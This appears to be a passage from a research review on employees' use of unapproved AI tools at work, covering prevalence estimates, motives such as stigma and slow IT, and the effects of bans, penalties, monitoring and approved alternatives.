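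Finding shadow AI in 26 of 27 organisations doesn't show how widely employees use it, because a single user is enough for an organisation to count. If one employee in a hundred used unapproved AI, an organisation with 1,000 staff would still have about ten users. The estimate of 80% to 90% would be much more informative, but it is one manager's impression. Most of the interviewees were executives, senior managers or heads of digital and data teams. Only one worked mainly in security and risk, and two in IT architecture or operations, the roles in which people are more likely to see the logs.

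The authors acknowledge that managers may not know what staff do day to day, and they did not design the study to produce percentages for a wider population. Managers may also understate problems when they speak to outsiders about critical infrastructure, even anonymously. But those who agreed to an interview about AI may have been unusually worried about it.

### Hidden agents

None of the managers reported unapproved AI agents, but this is weaker evidence than what they said about chatbots. A manager can easily notice that staff talk about ChatGPT but may never hear about a script on a developer's laptop. The sample is also small. Even if the researchers had chosen 27 organisations at random and could see everything in them, finding no agents would be compatible with about one organisation in ten having them.

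*Beyond Shadow AI* (Canzanese, 2026) reports data from the networks and laptops of Netskope's customers between June 2025 and July 2026. By the end of that period, 75% of the organisations used Claude Code and 58% used Codex, while hardly any had used either a year earlier.

The two findings may not conflict. An organisation may count as a user of Claude Code because of one developer, and Netskope's figures do not distinguish approved from unapproved use. The Australian interviews also ended in April 2026, three months before Netskope's data, when adoption was rising fast.

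Some of the managers may have described agents without calling them that. One said that staff used "Claude for coding", and another said that developers installed tools or set up models before asking for approval. The researchers classed such work as occasional and supervised by people. But Canale and Soulis use a broad definition of agents for monitoring, which includes a supervised coding assistant that runs commands. An unapproved copy of Claude Code could therefore count as casual shadow AI in one study and as an agent in another.

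### A rough range

No study measures the share of all employees who use AI outside sanctioned channels, but the figures above give a rough range. The low end is from Netskope's data, in which about 7% of workers used a personal AI account in a given month. This is probably too low for most workplaces, because the data leaves out private phones and shows low total AI use. If 30% of employees used AI each month, as in the LayerX data, and 47% of them had personal accounts, the share would be 14%.

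The highest estimate comes from a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. If 73% of employees use AI for work and 70% of those use free public tools, about 51% of all employees use such tools at least occasionally. That figure includes use of voice assistants, use of public tools that the employer allows, and use only a few times a year, so it probably overstated shadow AI at the time. But the survey is almost two years old, and AI use has grown a great deal since.

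A reasonable estimate is that 7% to 51% of employees use AI for work outside the channels their employer provides. For large organisations, Lenovo's range of a fifth to a third is the best guess available, mainly because its question comes closest to the definition of shadow AI. That range still depends on employees knowing what their IT department oversees.

The estimate counts people but doesn't measure how much they enter or how sensitive it is. It leaves out most use of local models, AI features that vendors add to approved software, and tools that agents create. It also provides little information about small firms, the self-employed or particular professions, though researchers have used the wording of scientific papers to estimate AI use among scientists.

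A large employer could get a much better figure for its own staff by comparing its logs with a list experiment. Suppose the logs show that 7% of employees use personal AI accounts, while a list experiment with 1,000 people puts unapproved use at 30%. Even with a margin of error of 11 points, the employer would know that its logs were missing most of the people who use unapproved AI.

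## Why employees use tools their employer has not approved

Research on shadow IT, most of it older than ChatGPT, links the use of unapproved software more to unsuitable official systems and slow IT departments than to ignorance or disobedience, which security managers often blame. Unsuitable systems and slow IT departments also lead people to use unapproved AI. But people who use AI risk looking lazy or incompetent, so some hide it even when their employer allows it.

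### What the shadow IT literature found

Klotz and colleagues reviewed 107 works published between January 2000 and August 2018 and sorted the causes of shadow IT into three groups. *Motivators* are reasons to want a different tool, such as an official system that lacks a needed function. *Enablers*, such as cloud services, make the tool easy to get. *Missing barriers* are things that might have stopped people but were absent, such as a policy they knew about.

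Shortcomings in the official systems and an IT department that is out of touch with the rest of the business each appear as motivators in 41% of the works. For example, some IT departments demand extensive documentation even for a small pilot project. Employees' own ambition and their colleagues' example come next, at 30%. Slow IT departments and easy access to technology each appear in 21%, but a lack of restrictions appears in only 12%.

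These percentages measure how often researchers discussed a cause, not how much shadow IT it produced. Of the 107 works, 45 were case or interview studies and only five were experiments. People who have broken a rule may also find it easier to blame a bad system than their own carelessness. Klotz and colleagues cite one result from Haag and colleagues that doesn't fit the usual explanation. In that study, people who used a shadow system considered the official one just as useful as nonusers did.

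Most of these causes apply equally to business-managed IT, which is not hidden. A slow official database explains why a sales team builds its own, but not why the team keeps quiet about it. An IT department that knows about the database can take it over, share responsibility for it or shut it down, so a team that expects a shutdown has a good reason not to mention it.

### Excusing a breach in advance

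*Neutralisation*, a theory from criminology, holds that people who accept a rule can still break it if they first find an excuse that stops them from feeling guilty. *Neutralization* (Siponen and Vance, 2010) applied the theory to company security rules. Respondents read a short story about an employee who breaks one of these rules. In one version, a manager copies a customer database with credit card numbers to an unencrypted USB drive so that he can work while travelling, although he knows that the company forbids this and recently reprimanded somebody for it.

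Respondents estimated the chance that they would do the same and rated how much they agreed with six types of excuse. The table shows how strongly agreement with each type correlated with the intention to break the rule.

| Excuse | The belief behind it | Correlation with intention |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to higher loyalties | Breaking the rule is fine if it gets the job done | 0.66 |
| Defence of necessity | A tight deadline leaves little choice | 0.57 |
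| Metaphor of the ledger | Good work makes up for an occasional breach | 0.55 |
| Denial of injury | The breach does no harm | 0.53 |
| Condemnation of the condemners | The rule is unreasonable or takes too much time | 0.45 |
| Denial of responsibility | The rule is unclear or nobody publicised it | 0.34 |

An employee who pastes a contract into a private chatbot account could use any of these six excuses. Each correlated more strongly with intention than the expectation of formal punishment did (−0.28).

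The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Someone who agrees that it is fine to break a rule to get a job done has almost said that they would break it. The survey also can't show that the excuse came first, because people may decide what to do and justify it afterwards. People who accepted one excuse tended to accept the others, so it is hard to tell which one matters.

A later survey of employees at four organisations asked specifically about shadow IT, covering both intentions and actual use. The ledger excuse, that a person's good work makes up for breaking a rule, predicted both. This makes it less likely that such excuses matter only when people answer questions about fictional employees.

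Neutralisation can only explain the behaviour of people who know they are breaking a rule, and many employees may not know. Klotz and colleagues cite research by Dittes and colleagues in which 80% of employees who violated IT standards did not know they had done so.

### A limited budget for inconvenience

In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) offered a different explanation, based on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies. They concluded that people weigh the burden a security rule places on them, and its perceived burden on the organisation, against its benefits. The *compliance budget* is the amount of effort an employee will tolerate for security. Every extra password and approval form uses up some of it. Once it runs out, the employee starts taking shortcuts, perhaps with a rule that is only a minor nuisance in itself.

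*"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) draws on 126 interviews at an energy company and a survey with 1,256 responses. In one survey question, a team faced a deadline, but some members could not open the files they needed, and getting permission took about a week. The most common choice, at 32.6%, was to email the restricted files to the whole team. The people who chose this rated it a serious breach, at four out of five. In their comments, most respondents described the harm from missing the deadline as certain and the harm from the breach as only possible.

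The survey shows that people can recognise a risk and take it anyway, so training that only explains the risk may change little. It doesn't show how many people would break the rule, because all four answers they could choose from involved breaking it.

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews, apparently from the same set. Security measures had slowed the work of 47 interviewees and blocked tasks for 53. Slow IT support had led 38 to find their own solutions. One new team member used colleagues' logins for about four months while waiting for access. Yet 108 of the 118 said they took steps to protect information. Some copied files to an unencrypted USB drive and then deleted them, without realising that deleted files are often recoverable. The interviewees had volunteered in response to a company newsletter, so they may have cared about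 security, or resented it, more than their colleagues did.

If permission took a minute instead of a week, the compliance budget implies that far fewer people would email the files, while neutralisation implies less change, at least among those who think their good work entitles them to an exception. None of these studies varied the wait, so they can't show which theory is right. The compliance budget is also hard to refute without a way to measure its size, because any breach can be attributed to an exhausted budget. Both theories may apply to the same person, because someone who excuses a breach by saying "I had no choice" may be right.

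### What is different about AI

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed managers, who gave many of the same reasons for shadow AI that appear in the older literature on shadow IT. Staff had deadlines to meet, and some official databases dated from the 1980s. Approval was slow because infrastructure operators often plan and budget four or five years ahead. Approved tools also cost the company money, whereas staff could use public ones for little or nothing.

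AI differs from other unapproved tools mostly in how easy it is to get. As one manager put it, "Everybody has Gemini on their phone". Employees also give up more by obeying a rule against AI. Using an encrypted USB drive might add a few minutes to a task, while doing without a chatbot might add an hour to every report. If the compliance budget works as described, such a rule would use it up quickly.

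Some managers said that executives' enthusiasm for AI had encouraged staff to experiment before there were clear rules. Others tolerated public tools as a stopgap. One expected to block them only after giving staff a company version, and another planned to end employees' own subscriptions once Copilot arrived. Where staff kept using public tools after approved ones were introduced, managers said the approved tools lacked features or were harder to get, though employees might give other reasons.

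Employees' answers suggest that habit matters too. Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* describes a survey of 2,003 UK employees in October 2025. Asked why they used unapproved tools, 41% said they were used to them from their private lives, and 28% said their company provided no approved option. Only 32% were concerned about the privacy of company or customer data they entered. This low level of concern is consistent with employees telling themselves that they do no harm, but they may not know the risk. Microsoft sells AI tools that employers could approve, so it benefits if they conclude that they should buy one.

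Approved tools often don't fully meet employees' needs. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* cites a survey of more than 1,000 US employees by Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site. In the survey, 52% said their employer provided approved AI tools, but just 33% said these fully met their needs. The share of employees with approved tools who were satisfied is nearly two thirds if the 33% refers to everyone surveyed, or one third if it refers only to those with approved tools.

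Many managers appear to know about unapproved use. In the same survey, 57% of users who had entered possibly sensitive information said their direct manager knew about their use of such tools and supported it. Some may have mistaken a manager's silence for support, but 93% of the executives and senior managers surveyed used unapproved tools themselves. Such tolerance predates AI. At the energy company, some managers considered password sharing acceptable while new staff waited for access.

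Only 10% of the employees in the Cybernews survey said their company strictly prohibited unapproved AI. Another 23% said it had no policy, 16% didn't know whether it had one, and 16% said it actively encouraged such use. Many people who use unapproved AI are therefore not breaking any rule that they know of. The IT department may not detect their use even when they do it openly in front of their manager.

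### Two reasons to hide it

Other employees also hide their AI use from their manager, partly because they fear punishment, such as the dismissal Samsung threatened. An employer can largely remove this fear by approving the tool.

The second reason is that employees fear seeming lazy, incompetent or easy to replace. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), a poster by Reif, Larrick and Soll of Duke University, explains where this fear comes from. AI reduces the effort and ability a person needs to get a result, so observers can no longer tell how much of a good report is the writer's own achievement, and they tend to assume that little of it is. This uncertainty remains even when the IT department has approved the tool.

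An employee who fears punishment has to stay out of the company's logs, perhaps by using a private phone, while one who fears colleagues' opinions can use the company account and not mention it. But if the second employee suspects that their manager reads the logs, a private account is safer, even when the company account is free and approved.

### How people judge colleagues who use AI

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025) reports four experiments, with 4,439 participants, in which the Duke researchers tested whether the second fear is justified. In the first experiment, 497 people imagined completing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and more replaceable, according to Dolan's *People who use AI may pay a social price* (2025).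 They were also less willing to tell others which tool they had used.

In the second experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated those helped by AI as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the others. The comparison with other kinds of help shows that people were not just marking employees down for needing help.

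In the third experiment, participants acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did, knowing that their own pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while those who used it often were more likely to choose the daily users.

In the last experiment, the penalty for using AI depended on the task. People who didn't use AI thought AI users were lazy and a poor fit for manual tasks such as writing notes by hand. The penalty disappeared when the task was sending personalised emails, which suited AI, and participants judged AI users a slightly better fit than the other candidates.

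All the participants judged strangers, and Reif notes that the effect may be weaker among people who already work together. Longtime colleagues have better evidence of each other's diligence than their choice of software.

Other researchers have found similar penalties for finished work. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI, although the code was identical. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, whereas Reif and colleagues found no difference by age or gender. People may also pay AI users less. In 11 studies with 3,846 participants, people consistently gave lower pay to workers who used AI than to those who did not.

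### When AI is allowed but visible

These experiments show that observers penalise AI users, but not that workers change their behaviour as a result. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, David Almog of Northwestern University tested whether they do by hiring 450 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to categorise images. Workers chose an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch to it. The AI was part of the job, so nobody had to fear punishment for using it.

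An evaluator would help decide which 30% of the workers to invite back at double the pay. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had changed their answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. Almog told both groups that the evaluator's instructions were to judge who would be most accurate if they repeated the task with AI.

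Workers who thought their use of AI was private switched to its recommendation in 30.5% of cases, compared with 26.2% when the evaluator could see it. Workers whose use was visible were also less accurate, at 76.4% instead of 79.1%. They reduced their chance of getting the better-paid job in order to look less dependent on AI. Telling workers that the evaluator already knew about their good record on Upwork made no difference.

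To find out what the workers feared, Almog then let each choose one quality for the company to praise in public feedback on their profile: effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. When the feedback would also reveal how much they had relied on AI, the share who chose confidence more than doubled. They apparently worried more about looking unable to think for themselves than about looking lazy.

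The fear was realistic. Almog later rehired some of the workers and had them rate one another. Their pay depended on how accurate their eventual partner was. They penalised a person slightly more for accepting three more AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong.

The experiment is good evidence that workers worry about their image even when AI is fully approved. But the effect was modest, since workers still accepted most of the recommendations they would have accepted in private. The experiment also measured how much workers avoided AI, not how much they concealed their use, because they had no way to hide it. An office worker can use a chatbot on a private phone and still appear not to need AI.

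### Whether the stigma will fade

The penalty for using AI may shrink as AI becomes ordinary. *Inspired or entitled?*, a 2026 paper on how people react to colleagues' AI-assisted performance, argues that AI use reveals less about a person once it is standard practice. The Duke experiments are consistent with this, since frequent AI users were less likely to judge others as lazy. *Observer Perceptions of GenAI Use and Interpersonal Trust* also points out that research is mixed on whether AI use makes people look less competent.

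Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that nearly 80% of office workers say they are completely open about their AI use with managers and colleagues. Their colleagues still rated AI users as lazier for identical work, but this difference almost disappeared at companies that celebrate AI. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, calls culture "the real fix". But companies that celebrate AI probably also employ more people who use it, which alone could explain the result.

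While using AI at work carries a stigma, employees have a reason to hide it. People trust someone less when that person admits to using AI, and less still when they find out some other way, according to University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*. Even if employees lost twice as much trust by being found out as by admitting it, those who thought the chance of discovery was below one half would still expect to lose less by staying silent. Using a private account helps keep that chance low.

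## What bans, penalties and approved alternatives do inside organisations

When an employer bans unapproved AI, some employees stop using it and others carry on where the employer can't see them. There seems to be no published before-and-after count of how many do each. Research on workplace monitoring and punishment offers some guidance, though most of it covers older habits such as private web browsing on company time. Penalties appear to have a moderate effect that can fade within weeks. Approved tools bring a larger share of AI use into company accounts, but they also encourage more people to use AI, so the number of people with private accounts may not fall.

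### How an employee might weigh up a ban

Security researchers borrowed *deterrence theory* from criminology in the 1980s. It assumes that people compare what they gain from breaking a rule with what they expect to lose. Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2022), in *Common Misunderstandings of Deterrence Theory in Information Systems Research*, trace it back to Hobbes, Beccaria and Bentham. The last two thought that punishment had to be certain, severe and prompt. A simple version that ignores promptness gives each way of using AI a value:

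Net benefit = benefit − (chance of detection × penalty)

The employee picks the route with the highest net benefit, or does without AI if every route has a negative one. The choice depends on the chance the employee perceives, which may be far from the real one.

Suppose using a chatbot on the company laptop saves an employee effort worth 30 points per report. Using one on a private phone saves only 22, because the employee has to get the text onto the phone and read the answer on a small screen. The employer then bans chatbots and threatens a penalty of 400 points. The employee puts the chance of getting caught at 20% on the laptop and 1% on the phone.

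| Route | Net benefit before the ban | Expected penalty | Net benefit after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on the laptop | 30 | 0.20 × 400 = 80 | −50 |
| Chatbot on the phone | 22 | 0.01 × 400 = 4 | 18 |
| No AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This employee moves to the phone. The employer could prevent this only by raising the penalty above 2,200 points or the perceived chance of detection on the phone above 5.5%. A colleague who gains only 10 points on the laptop and 2 on the phone would stop using AI altogether. The ban therefore stops the people who gain least from AI, while those who gain most, who are probably also the heaviest users, move to their phones.

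An approved tool changes the result even if it is mediocre. If it is worth 20 points and carries no penalty, the employee will prefer it to the phone after the ban. Without the ban, the employee would have kept using the better chatbot on the laptop. In this example, the employee moves to an approved channel only when the organisation combines the ban with an approved tool.

The model leaves out habit, excuses and the fear of looking lazy, which can also affect the choice.

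### What a ban looks like in the logs

In a hypothetical company with 1,000 staff, 400 use AI where the logs record it and 100 use it where they don't. After a ban, the logs show only 40 users. The table gives three situations that would produce the same logs.

| Situation | Visible users | Unseen users | All users | Change in all users | Lost visible use that was displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
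| Before the ban | 400 | 100 | 500 | | |
| Everyone who leaves the logs stops | 40 | 100 | 140 | −72% | 0% |
| Most of them move to phones | 40 | 350 | 390 | −22% | 69% |
| All of them move to phones | 40 | 460 | 500 | 0% | 100% |

Logged use falls by 90% in all three situations. The last column divides the rise in unseen users by the fall in visible ones. In the third row, for example, there are 250 more unseen users and 360 fewer visible ones, which gives about 69%. The manager sees only the logs and so can't tell the three situations apart.

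Even an employer that knew how many people used AI unseen could misjudge the effect of a ban. AI use has grown quickly, so the number of unseen users might have risen from 100 to 200 without the ban. In that case, the ban pushed only 150 people into unseen use, or 42% of those who stopped appearing in the logs.

Counting people can also exaggerate displacement, because those who switch to phones may make fewer requests on a less convenient device. Suppose everyone made nine requests a week before the ban, and those who moved to phones now make three. In the third row, users fall by 22% but requests fall by 55%. An employer worried about leaks might consider that a success, although it now has no record of the remaining requests.

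An employer could learn more by running an anonymous list experiment before and after the ban. With 1,000 respondents each time, the margin of error on the change would be wide, at about 16 percentage points, but the employer would probably still detect the rise in unseen use in this example, from 10% to 35% of staff. Banning AI in some departments a few months before others would help separate the effect of the ban from general growth in AI use.

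### Evidence on penalties

D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009), in *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*, surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies. They concluded that awareness of security policies, training, and monitoring deter misuse of company systems by making punishment seem more likely or more severe. The expected severity of punishment reduced people's intention to misuse systems more than the expected chance of getting caught did.

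If this held for AI, a harsh enough penalty could deter people from using it even on private phones, where they are unlikely to get caught. But other studies have had conflicting results. Siponen and colleagues found 67 empirical studies of deterrence in information security, of which 26 supported the theory, 27 partly supported it and 14 did not. Some found that only the severity of punishment mattered, and others that only its certainty did. In one, people who expected harsher punishment were less inclined to comply. The tally is crude because it treats any statistically significant result as support, and so counts a small study that missed a real effect as evidence against the theory.

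*Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, a meta-analysis by Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot, avoids this problem by combining effect sizes from 95 papers on compliance with security policies. The effects of detection and punishment were medium-sized, between 0.30 and 0.50, according to *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, an online appendix that lists 53 studies. A correlation of 0.4 would account for about 16% of the differences between people, so penalties matter less than other factors combined.

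Even this may overstate the effect of penalties. Of the 53 studies in the appendix, 49 relied entirely on self-reports. Respondents who want to look law-abiding may say both that their company punishes misuse and that they would never misuse anything, which produces a correlation even if the threat of punishment doesn't change behaviour.

Only a few studies deal with shadow IT itself. A 2017 survey by Silic and colleagues, one of the 53, found that neither formal penalties, colleagues' disapproval nor shame made people less likely to say they would use it. *Shadow IT Behavior of Financial Executives in Germany and Italy* compared how executives in the two countries responded to the threat of severe sanctions. The Italians behaved as the researchers had predicted. Among the Germans, a habit of sorting out their own IT outweighed a strict policy and awareness of the security risks. Both groups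 may have been less inclined to use shadow IT when a data breach seemed likely, so explaining the risks as well as the penalties might help.

### How long monitoring works

Studies based on company records show what people did, rather than what they said they would do. Shepherd and Mejias (2016), in *Nontechnical Deterrence Effects of Mild and Severe Internet Use Policy Reminders*, used web logs to test two messages to a company's staff. After a mild reminder that the company's computers and internet connection were for business only, non-work internet use fell by 12% but was back to its old level after a week. About a year later, a sterner message told employees that the company was monitoring them and would punish violations. Non-work use fell by 33% and was still below its earlier level after three weeks.

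The logs covered the company's systems, so they would have missed an employee who switched to a personal phone. Some of the 33% may therefore be displacement to other devices. The same doubt applies to any study that evaluates a rule using records from the equipment the rule covers.

Employees spend an estimated one to two hours of each workday on private internet use (Culverhouse College of Business, *Discipline Employees for Wasting Time Online?*, 2024). Jiang, Siponen and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior*, followed employees whose employer had started to monitor their internet use. Private use fell because employees worried about punishment and their privacy, but they also did fewer helpful things beyond their job description. Four months later, private use was no longer lower than before monitoring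 began, but employees were still doing less for the organisation.

Punishing people may have a more lasting effect than watching them. In a field study by Hensel and Kacprzak, also listed in *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, an organisation punished some employees for breaking its internet rules. This also affected the behaviour of their unpunished colleagues, and the effect lasted for the remaining three months of data. The study had no control group, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the result. Another of the 53 studies found that monitoring deterred private browsing only when combined with sanctions. Perhaps employees who know they are being watched eventually learn that nothing happens to those who get caught.

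Monitoring can also provoke *reactance*, an urge to win back a freedom that feels lost. Posey and colleagues found in 2011 that computer monitoring was associated with more insider abuse of company systems. Their survey covered a single point in time, so it may also be that companies with more abuse monitor more. In an experiment by Khansa and colleagues, monitoring reduced private internet use but made employees less loyal. Li and colleagues found that harsh penalties can even discourage compliance among people who already think the behaviour is wrong, perhaps because they find threats insulting.

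D'Arcy and Hovav found in 2009 that monitoring had less influence on people who were good with computers and on those who spent more days working outside the office. Employees like these are well placed to use AI on equipment their employer does not manage.

### Fines for bankers' private messages

Few employers have faced as much pressure as American banks and brokers to stop staff using unapproved tools. US rules require these firms to keep many of their employees' business messages, so firms break the rules when staff discuss business over WhatsApp or private text messages, which regulators call *off-channel communications*. In December 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission fined JPMorgan businesses a total of $200 million. Employees, including supervisors responsible for preventing the practice, had sent such messages since at least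 2018. In September 2022 the two regulators announced penalties of about $1.8 billion against a group of other large firms. By the end of 2024 the SEC had brought cases against more than 100 firms.

The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that Morgan Stanley had also taken between a few thousand dollars and more than $1 million from employees who had broken the rules. In the deterrence model, the penalty rose greatly for both the firms and some of their staff.

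It is much less clear whether bankers changed their behaviour. The long run of fines does not prove that they ignored the warnings, because many of the later cases concerned messages from 2019 or 2020, before the JPMorgan fine. If a firm now finds fewer private messages, its staff may be following the rules more closely or deleting their messages more carefully. Showing a real change would require comparing samples from employees' own phones before and after the fines. Regulators had firms collect messages from some employees' phones during the investigations, and learned from them how common the practice was, but they have not published a comparison over time.

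The JPMorgan case also shows how poorly a firm's own records capture this kind of behaviour. While its staff were using private messages, the bank received many SEC requests for documents and often did not search their personal devices, so its answers could look complete when they weren't.

Private AI use is even harder to detect than private messaging. A banker's message has a recipient, who may keep a copy, hand it to a regulator or complain. When a banker asks a chatbot for help on a personal phone, usually no one else is in the conversation, and only the provider has another copy. Very large fines left it uncertain whether bankers had stopped messaging privately, so an ordinary company with milder penalties can't assume that a ban on chatbots has worked.

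### Australian operators that block AI

Most evidence on AI bans consists of managers' expectations. All the infrastructure operators that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed blocked DeepSeek on government advice, but only a few had tried to block all unapproved AI tools. Managers at several operators thought that wider blocking would drive people to personal devices. One said that once that happens, "we can't have those conversations" about safe use. Another pointed out that employees can photograph their screens. Some compared a ban on generative AI to banning pens or phones.

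These managers know their staff, but they were predicting a ban's effects, and none offered measurements. They also had a reason to believe in displacement, because it justified their decision to allow AI and monitor it. Academic papers and industry reports often make the same argument. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues note that much of this literature recommends policies without testing them, and that few studies use data from real organisations.

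The only operator to report no shadow AI had blocked public tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. On a favourable reading, it acted before employees had formed a habit of using them, unlike the operator that introduced its policy when staff were already using ChatGPT. Blocking every tool at once also left employees no easy substitute on their work computers.

The other reading is that staff at this operator use AI on their phones without management knowing. The interviewee who reported no shadow AI also said that some of the company's databases date from the 1980s, so employees there seem to have as much reason as anyone to want better tools. An anonymous staff survey could settle the question. Without one, the evidence for the operator's success is limited to what managers have seen.

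Other operators' experience suggests that blocking alone does not guarantee that an organisation will have no shadow AI to report. One operator banned all unapproved tools after introducing an approved one, yet was among the 26 that described shadow AI, though some of that use may have happened before the ban.

Surveys on whether employees would defy a ban add little evidence. In a 2024 survey by Software AG, a software company, nearly half said they would keep using their own AI tools even if their employer banned them. But saying this to a pollster carries no risk, and people may not picture a warning from their manager when they answer. In the Edinburgh Napier survey, two thirds of students who used AI said they would obey a ban, an answer that makes them look good. Stated intentions can therefore overstate or understate defiance. They also don't show how often people would use AI after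 a ban, or whether they would use it on a laptop or a phone.

### A result that follows from the assumptions

Bello and Hastings seem to offer stronger evidence, concluding from their model of AI governance that prohibition leaves an organisation with almost as much risk as doing nothing. The model ranks organisations on five levels, from "prohibition" at the bottom to "optimized" at the top, by how many of seven types of technical control they use.

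The prohibition level has a written ban and no technical controls. Since only such controls can narrow the governance gap in their model, the gap stays at its starting value of about 0.77. Their overall score, which runs from 1 to 5, behaves in the same way:

Score = 1 + 4(0.4R + 0.3C + 0.3T)

*R* is the reduction in risk from technical controls, *C* is the share of existing AI rules the organisation can enforce, and *T* is the share of controls in use. Under prohibition, *R* and *T* are zero and *C* is about 0.23, so the score is about 1.3. Prohibition comes last because none of the values assigned to it could raise the score.

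A ban enforced with software would score quite differently. Tools that block AI websites first appear at the third level, called "guardrails". A company that banned AI and enforced the ban with that level's three controls would have a gap of 0.47, the same as a company that used those controls alongside approved tools. The model has no term for employees who switch to their phones, so it cannot show whether bans displace AI use. The paper describes the model as directional rather than empirical.

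At a US community bank, an employee used a personal account on a personal device to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank reported this to the SEC in May 2026, blocked unapproved AI sites and restricted access to data. Only the restricted access would make it harder for someone to do the same on a private phone with its own connection.

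### Approved tools

Many of the Australian operators gave staff an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot, hoping it would replace public ones. One manager said that staff who weren't given the tools would find a way to use them. Another said only that people would use shadow AI "less", which is closer to what happened. Managers told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that approved tools reduced the risk, although some staff kept using public ones. When employees asked for ChatGPT or Claude, one operator showed them that Copilot could run some of the same models.

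Danish data suggest that employers strongly influence how many workers use AI. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are likely to be useful. Among workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use, 83% had used chatbots, compared with 47% of those whose employers did not. Part of this difference may exist because employers with enthusiastic staff are more likely to encourage AI. The figures also cover all chatbot use, so they don't measure how much private use the encouragement replaced.

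Encouraging AI use on a large scale can make hidden use appear to fall much more than it has. Suppose that 470 of a company's 1,000 employees use AI, 200 of them in private accounts. After the company introduces an approved tool, 830 use AI, 150 of them in private accounts. The share of AI users with private accounts falls from 43% to 18%, although the number falls by only 50. Most of the fall in the share comes from the addition of people who had not used AI before.

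Netskope's data show a similar pattern. In the year to October 2025, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, but the share of all workers with them rose from roughly 4% to 7%. The share of AI users with both personal and company accounts also seems to have risen, from about 3% to 9%, so some employees evidently added a company account and kept their own.

Company accounts may have prevented a good deal of hidden use. If 78% of AI users had still used personal accounts in October 2025, about 12% of workers would have used one instead of 7%. This difference is an upper estimate of the benefit, because some people would never have started using AI without a company tool. Part of the apparent improvement could also come from workers switching to private phones, if companies blocked personal accounts on laptops when they introduced their own tools, as some of the Australian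 operators planned to do.

Samsung followed the opposite order. It imposed a ban in 2023, then offered employees its own model, and approved outside chatbots in 2026. The deterrence example suggests that an in-house model only has to be good enough that employees don't bother using a chatbot on their private phones, but that becomes harder as those chatbots improve.

### On-screen notices

Some organisations allow access to a site but show employees a warning first. One Australian operator uses a screen to warn staff not to share sensitive data. It also reported that employees had shared code containing personal information with an outside AI tool, though it is unclear whether the warning was in place by then.

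The best test of such notices comes from ordinary web browsing. Glassman, Prosch and Shao (2015), in *To monitor or not to monitor*, studied a workplace internet filter that could block a site, limit use with a quota, or ask for confirmation. Asking for confirmation reduced private browsing the most. The result is based on system records rather than employees' own reports, but those records would not show browsing on a phone.

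In the deterrence model, a notice has an advantage over a ban because it keeps the employee on the laptop, where the employer has a record. If clicking through the notice lowers the chatbot's value on the laptop by two points, to 28, that is still more than the 22 points it is worth on the phone. The notice also appears when somebody is about to enter data, unlike Shepherd and Mejias's mild reminder, whose effect was gone after a week. But people may learn to click through a screen they see ten times a day, and some employees could still move to their phones if they associate the notice with punishment.

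### Amnesties and what follows discovery

In an *amnesty*, an employer invites employees to report their use of unapproved tools and promises not to punish them for it. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues list amnesties among measures that other writers recommend, but there appears to be no study of how many people come forward. An amnesty removes the penalty for past use but not the fear of looking lazy or incompetent, and employees may also expect to lose a tool they rely on.

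Financial regulators have applied the same principle to firms. In September 2024 the SEC charged Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank, over private business messages but imposed no fine, because the firm had reported the problem itself, cooperated and improved its procedures. This gives other firms a reason to look for violations. An employee who admits using a private chatbot has no such precedent unless the employer has treated earlier cases well.

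How organisations respond once they know about unapproved tools therefore matters. In *Leaving the Shadow*, Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner interviewed 29 people about 27 shadow systems that had come to light, mostly at medium-sized and large organisations headquartered in Germany or Switzerland. The table groups their cases by outcome.

| What the organisation did | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
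| Shut the system down without a replacement | 4 | Software that planned lorry routes at a recycling firm |
| Replaced it with another system | 11 | A tool for pricing contracts at a reinsurance company |
| Kept it under the IT department's control | 4 | A market data system at a bank |
| Left it with the department that had created it | 8 | A customer database in a bank's marketing department |

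Organisations discontinued 15 systems after discovering them, but in 23 of the 27 cases employees still had something that did the job. Nearly all the discontinued systems had both technical faults and human ones, such as dependence on a single developer. The recycling firm's software ran on outdated technology, and the company that wrote it had gone bankrupt. Systems that worked well usually survived. The IT department tended to take over useful systems where policies were strict, while relaxed policies let the original department keep control.

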